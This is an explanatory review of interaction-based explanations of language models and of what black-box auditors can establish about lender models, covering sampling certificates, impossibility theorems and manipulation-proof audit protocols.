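The study's best evidence about natural text comes from changing one phrase in a complete case, in which two men rob Andy at knifepoint on his way home from work. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. This finding does not depend on any index or masking method, though it might not hold under other changes to the wording.

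The interaction scores did not predict which occupations would change the answer.

| Andy's occupation | Score of the occupation alone | SaulLM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.19 | Robbery |
| Policeman | 0.16 | Robbery |
| Lawyer | 0.13 | Robbery |
| Programmer | 0.20 | Not mentioned |

Chen and colleagues point to the group "occupation, a day's work, belongings", whose score fell from 0.22 for a judge to 0.06 for a volunteer. But the score was also 0.22 for a programmer. A likely reason for the mismatch is that these scores explain only the log-odds of "Robbery", while the answer also depends on the log-odds of "Not mentioned". Using the difference between the two as v would fit the question better.

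The reliable share also did not reveal the occupation bias. It was slightly higher for the volunteer (84.0%) than for the judge (81.4%), even though the answer for the volunteer was wrong. The group that the researchers single out counts as reliable because "belongings" is labelled relevant and the occupation is labelled irrelevant rather than forbidden. Labelling the occupation as forbidden would correct this.

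Some evidence suggests that interactions recur across inputs. Ren and colleagues found that, in a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, a motorbike's light and front wheel usually had a positive joint effect. Recurrence makes prediction possible, but a proper test would use interactions from one set of cases to predict the model's answers in new ones, and check whether they predict better than single-word scores.

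### Interactions during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues use interactions to study supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of good responses. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on legal questions, general instructions or emotion labels for Reddit comments. They divided the interactions into those that stayed salient throughout training, those that disappeared and those that emerged.

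Most removals occurred within about the first 1,000 training steps. A second model fine-tuned on the same data shared almost none of the removed interactions, but in most cases it shared more than half of the preserved ones, weighted by strength. Later training added many interactions among larger groups of words, with positive and negative effects that largely cancelled out. As these appeared, the gap between training and test loss widened. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning first mainly removes noise and then starts to overfit, and that very large fine-tuning datasets may add little.

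The association with test loss is the strongest part of this evidence because it connects the interactions to performance on new text. But test loss already measures overfitting directly and needs far less computation. Interactions would be useful for deciding when to stop training only if they gave an earlier or more reliable warning of overfitting than test loss does, and the study doesn't test this.

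The study's method of sorting interactions also produces some of the result. An interaction leaves the preserved group permanently if its score falls below the threshold at any checkpoint. Strong interactions are less likely to fall below it, so the preserved group would be stronger on average even if all the changes were random. Weak interactions that fluctuate around the threshold would count as removed or newly emerged. However, random fluctuation would not easily explain why most new interactions appear late in training.

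Zhang and colleagues also predicted the correct token from each group of interactions alone, and the preserved interactions gave a lower loss than the removed ones. This adds little to the cancellation result, because the predicted probability depends only on the sum of the scores. Any group that cancels to zero gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, whatever effects its members have on masked inputs.

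The conclusion about large datasets does not follow from the experiment. Training went through the data 30 times, with 64 examples per step. One pass through the 58,000 Reddit comments takes at most about 900 steps, so the useful early stage lasted roughly one pass, and most later training repeated the same comments. Overfitting is unsurprising with so much repetition, and new examples might have had a different effect.

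### Internal computation

Both studies replace the words' numerical representations at the model's input and record probabilities at its output, without examining the steps in between. A lookup table that stored the model's output for each of the 1,024 masked prompts would have the same interactions as the model, although it computes its answers differently. Interaction scores therefore can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs, though they do rule out any proposed mechanism that would produce different ones.

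Proponents sometimes qualify their claims. Chen and colleagues write that universal matching only "partially guarantees" that an interaction represents a pattern "equivalently used" by the model. This is correct if "equivalently" means only that the outputs match on masked inputs, but it does not justify treating each interaction as a separate step in the model's reasoning.

Sparsity and agreement between models don't settle the question either, because models trained on similar text could produce similar outputs by different means. Changing the model's internal activity would give more direct evidence. For "green hand", a researcher could look for a component that is active only when both words are present, disable it, and check whether the pair's score disappears while other scores stay about the same. If the same thing happened in new sentences, it would be good evidence that the interaction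 corresponds to part of the model's computation.

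## What a black-box auditor can establish

An outside auditor of a lender usually can't look inside the model, let alone disable parts of it. The conclusions within reach depend on the auditor's access:

- A querying auditor has black-box access, so they choose the inputs, see the outputs and compute any explanations themselves.
- A receiving auditor gets decisions and explanations from the lender for a set of real cases.
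- An inside auditor can read the model's weights and code, or its training data.

The claims also differ in strength. "Switching gender changed this applicant's decision" is about one tested input. "Switching gender would change fewer than 1% of decisions" is about a population, and "the model never uses the gender column" is about every possible input.

| Auditor | Reliance on a tested input | Upper limit for a population | No reliance on any input |
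|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Yes, with two queries | Yes, from a random sample | Only by testing every possible input |
| Receiving | Only if two cases differ in nothing but gender | Rarely, since such pairs are scarce | No |
| Inside | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the model is simple enough to read |

An auditor who can inspect a model's internals can establish that a linear model gives gender a weight of zero, or that a decision tree never splits on it. With a large neural network, the auditor can rarely tell from the weights whether it uses gender.

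### A certificate from 300 records

An auditor who can query the model can put an upper bound on its reliance on gender without computing any explanation. The auditor draws 300 applicants at random, runs each record as it is and again with gender switched, and counts the decisions that change. Suppose none do. If switching gender would change 1% of all decisions, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that switching gender would change fewer than 1% of decisions.

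In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use this test as their baseline and note that it works for any type of model. Ruling out a rate of ε or more with error probability δ takes about ln(1/δ) / ε pairs. A limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence needs about 3,000 pairs, and a limit of 1% at 99% confidence needs about 460. If one of the 300 decisions changes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor has proof that the model relied on gender in that case.

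A rate just under 1% could still affect almost 1,000 of 100,000 applicants, and they might all belong to one small group. If gender decided every case in a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample of 300 would miss the group entirely 22% of the time. An auditor concerned about that group would need to draw 300 records from it.

The certificate can also be correct for a model that does use the feature. Yadav and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict credit card default, and 20 of its 1,030 nodes split on sex. Random testing took an average of 905 queries to find the first changed decision.

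Bounding the average size of the effect takes more data than bounding how often decisions change. Suppose the output is a probability, and switching gender moves it by 0.02 on average across the 300 records. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the changes are distributed, then puts the population average below about 0.09. That bound is 0.07 above the sample average, and cutting this margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 records.

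The certificate avoids the choices of index, baseline and salience threshold that can change an interaction score. But it depends on a random sample and on switching gender together with any substitutes for it, such as title. It applies to the lender's real decisions only if the audited model is the deployed one.

### What an interaction score adds

Interaction scores can help the auditor decide where to test next. Suppose gender affects decisions only for applicants with short employment in one region. They make up 2% of all applicants, and switching gender would reverse the decision for a quarter of them. That is 0.5% of all applicants, so an auditor who switched gender in 300 random records would see no reversed decision 22% of the time.

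If the auditor can see predicted risks, though, they will find about six people from this group in the sample whose risk changes with gender. Explaining that change could show that it depends on the employment and region columns. The auditor could then test 20 more people from the group, and the chance of seeing no reversal among them would be 0.3%. The result would describe that group and should be kept separate from the estimate for all applicants.

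A misleading score does little harm in this role because the direct test, which takes 40 model runs, will expose it. Missing a real interaction is more serious because it may leave the affected group untested.

Yadav and colleagues measured how much truthful explanations of other kinds reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A decision-path explanation lists the splits that led to a tree's prediction. These explanations cut the average number of queries from 905 to 54 for the credit default tree, and from 248 to 11 for a tree that predicts income. For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation (the nearest input that gets a different decision) is enough to show whether a feature has any weight. These reductions may not extend to Shapley interaction scores, because a decision path identifies features the tree used, whereas a Shapley interaction score averages over many masked inputs.

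Auditors also can't assume that an explanation that does well on technical metrics will be useful to people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether standard metrics predicted how clear participants in a fraud review study found an explanation or how confident they felt. The metrics included how quickly the model's certainty fell as the top features were removed, and how much the scores changed after small changes to the input. None had a positive association with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

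The estimated increase in the odds of a higher confidence rating ranged from 2% to 58% across the eight versions, a more mixed result than the abstract's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". The evidence on accuracy is imprecise. For the version with the best estimate, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher than without an explanation, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% lower to 74% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

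The participants saw only single-feature scores, and their task was to judge transactions rather than audit a model. A more relevant experiment would hide a known interaction in a model and test whether auditors who see interaction scores find it with fewer queries than auditors who don't.

### Equal scores for models that behave differently

People often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if the applicant changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can be no better than guessing. To see why, suppose an applicant earns 50,000, and the background rows are split evenly between incomes of 20,000 and 80,000. The table gives the predicted risk of default under three models that use only income.

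| Income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | Effect of earning 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

In all three models, income has a Shapley value of 0.4 − (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. The applicant cannot tell from this score whether a higher income would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

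The theorem covers any test that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the applicant's data. The test's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The result rests on four assumptions:

- The scores satisfy efficiency, which the paper calls completeness.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
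- The feature is continuous, and some background data lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The model could be any member of a family rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks generally are.

For SHAP, the proof uses marginal masking. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional masking but leave it to future work.

Adding interaction scores to the report does not help an auditor distinguish the models constructed in the proof. These models are sums of single-feature functions, so under marginal masking every pair and larger set of features scores zero on all five indices.

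Masked inputs can also fail to reveal a local interaction. A model could include a term that depends jointly on income and savings but is zero whenever either column has the applicant's value or a background value. Masked inputs contain only those values, so the term contributes to none of the scores. It would still affect the prediction if the applicant's income and savings both changed to new values.

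The theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no gender column, which has no values in between. If 40% of the background rows are men, masking only a woman's gender changes the average output by 0.4 times the effect of switching it. An auditor can therefore calculate the effect of switching gender from the values of v, but may not be able to from the reported scores. In the earlier example where gender's effects cancelled, its Shapley value was zero but switching it reversed the sign of the output.

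The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

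One recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. For example, an auditor might want to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, an auditor using about 20,000 queries will find such an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, from just five for a single feature.

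### Checking explanations the lender supplies

A receiving auditor has a harder task, because the lender chooses what to disclose. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that consist of a region around the applicant and a simple rule for it. For example, a lender might claim that it rejects everyone with an income below 30,000 and at least two existing loans. The auditor can check this claim against the decisions for other applicants in the region.

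An auditor may struggle to find enough people covered by the same explanation. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain one such person on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. With many features, accurate rules may cover very few people. In one dataset they constructed, any linear rule for certain points either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one record in a billion.

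As the paper acknowledges, these bounds don't apply to Shapley values, because a Shapley explanation doesn't specify a region or a rule. This makes supplied Shapley scores harder to check against other people's decisions. For example, a score of 0.2 for gender and occupation doesn't imply a definite decision for any other real applicant.

Efficiency does allow a basic consistency check. With marginal masking and fixed background data, v(no players) is the same for everyone. Under k-SII, STII or FSII, the model's output for an applicant minus the sum of that applicant's scores should therefore be the same for all applicants. But a lender that moved 0.2 from the pair of gender and occupation to income would still pass this check. To detect the change, the auditor would have to recompute some of the scores, which requires query access and the lender's exact settings.

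If the auditor distrusts the lender, an explanation may not be worth checking even when it can be checked. Yadav and colleagues discuss anchors, which are regions where nearly all cases get the same decision. By their formula, verifying the claimed share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples from the region. The switching test needs only 300 pairs to rule out a 1% rate, so they recommend using it without explanations when the lender is likely to lie.

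### A different model after the audit

A company could also pass an honest audit and then change its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its conclusion would hold for any model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. They measure demographic parity, the difference in approval rates between two groups, rather than reliance on a feature.

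Random sampling can estimate this difference accurately, but it doesn't prevent the company from changing the model afterward. In one example, the auditor sees the decisions for half of one group. If the model can give any combination of decisions, the company can later change the decisions for the other half, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

An auditor who knows the type of model may be able to do better. With a linear model, the answers for a few well-chosen records limit the possible answers for many others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this advantage disappears for models flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. One answer from such a model gives no information about the next, so no strategy for choosing records gives more protection than random sampling. The proof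 assumes yes-or-no decisions, a finite set of possible inputs and a company that never contradicts an audited answer.

The 300-record certificate has the same weakness. It fixes only 600 of the model's answers, and a sufficiently flexible new model could reproduce those and use gender for everyone else. Repeating the test later with new records is a simple safeguard. If the new model's decisions depended on gender for 5% of applicants, a test of 100 fresh pairs would miss this only 0.6% of the time, provided the company did not switch back to the original model for the second test.

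Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company can add after an audit with a limited budget. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group. If the auditor checks B records and the larger group has s members, the company can widen the gap by at least

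(N − B) / s.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.1. Then N is 400 + 500 = 900. Even if the auditor picks the 300 records that restrict the lender most, the lender can still change the other 600 and widen the gap by 0.6, to 0.7. To prevent any increase, the auditor would have to check 900 of the 2,000 records.

This calculation assumes that the company's model can fit any set of decisions and that the company wants the largest possible gap. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the achievable increases were smaller than the formula gives. Most lenders would also have little reason to approve every man and reject nearly every unaudited woman. The result is better read as a limit on what the audit can guarantee than as a forecast.

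### Linking the audit to the model in use

Even during an audit, a lender can answer the auditor's queries with a compliant model while a different one decides real applications. According to Yadav and colleagues, an auditor who sees only those answers cannot detect the substitution.

An auditor can expose manipulated answers by checking them against an independent second source. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues compare the official audit interface with evidence the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see. They cite discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official research interface and its public app during the 2024 European elections.

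An auditor of a lender could use decision letters collected from applicants as the second source, submit the same applications through the audit interface, and compare the decisions. If the submitted data match the original applications exactly and the model is deterministic, a single discrepancy shows that the audited system differs from the one that produced the letters' decisions.

Matching is often imperfect, for example when the auditor has to infer gender from first names. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used such a method that was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches on average, while a company that had altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. In a test on census data, they detected manipulation 70% of the time using 127 comparisons within a budget of 750 queries. The auditor must measure the matching error independently,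 because the company could overstate it to hide its alterations.

Decision letters can confirm the model's answers only for real applications. A switching test also uses records of people who don't exist, such as an applicant identical to a real one except for gender. No letter shows how the deployed model would treat them, so a lender could answer truthfully for real applicants and ignore gender whenever it recognises an artificial record.

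Audits are less vulnerable to this if the company can't recognise them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

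One auditing protocol makes the company commit to answers for a large set of records. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through an encryption method that hides which records the auditor chose. The subset includes some records whose real decisions the auditor already knows.

Suppose an ordinary audit covers 200 men and 200 women, and the difference in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. The company can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor has five known records, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company, it would detect the changes about 2% of the time. If the 400 records are instead drawn secretly from 2,000, the company would need to change 220 answers to pass, and the chance of detection would be 37%, according to the paper's formula.

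The second figure may be too high, because 220 changes guarantee at least a 95% chance of passing, but fewer might be enough. In calculations for three real datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that the protocol often roughly doubled the probability of detection, but that probability remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the records.

Hiding the selection is less useful in a switching test, because the company still sees the whole set and can easily spot pairs that differ only in gender. The auditor would learn more by submitting the two versions in each pair separately, through the channel that ordinary applicants use. The result would also come directly from the deployed model.

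An auditor with deeper access could make that link another way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. They call for third-party auditors with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters and training data. Such an auditor could rerun logged applications and compare the results with the decisions the lender sent. The auditor could also draw the background data and recompute the interaction scores without relying on the lender's software.

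A lender that wants to keep its model confidential could give it to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries. Yadav and colleagues suggest this arrangement. They also point to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a lender prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Such proofs could confirm that every answer came from the same model. The auditor would still need to test whether that model relies on gender.
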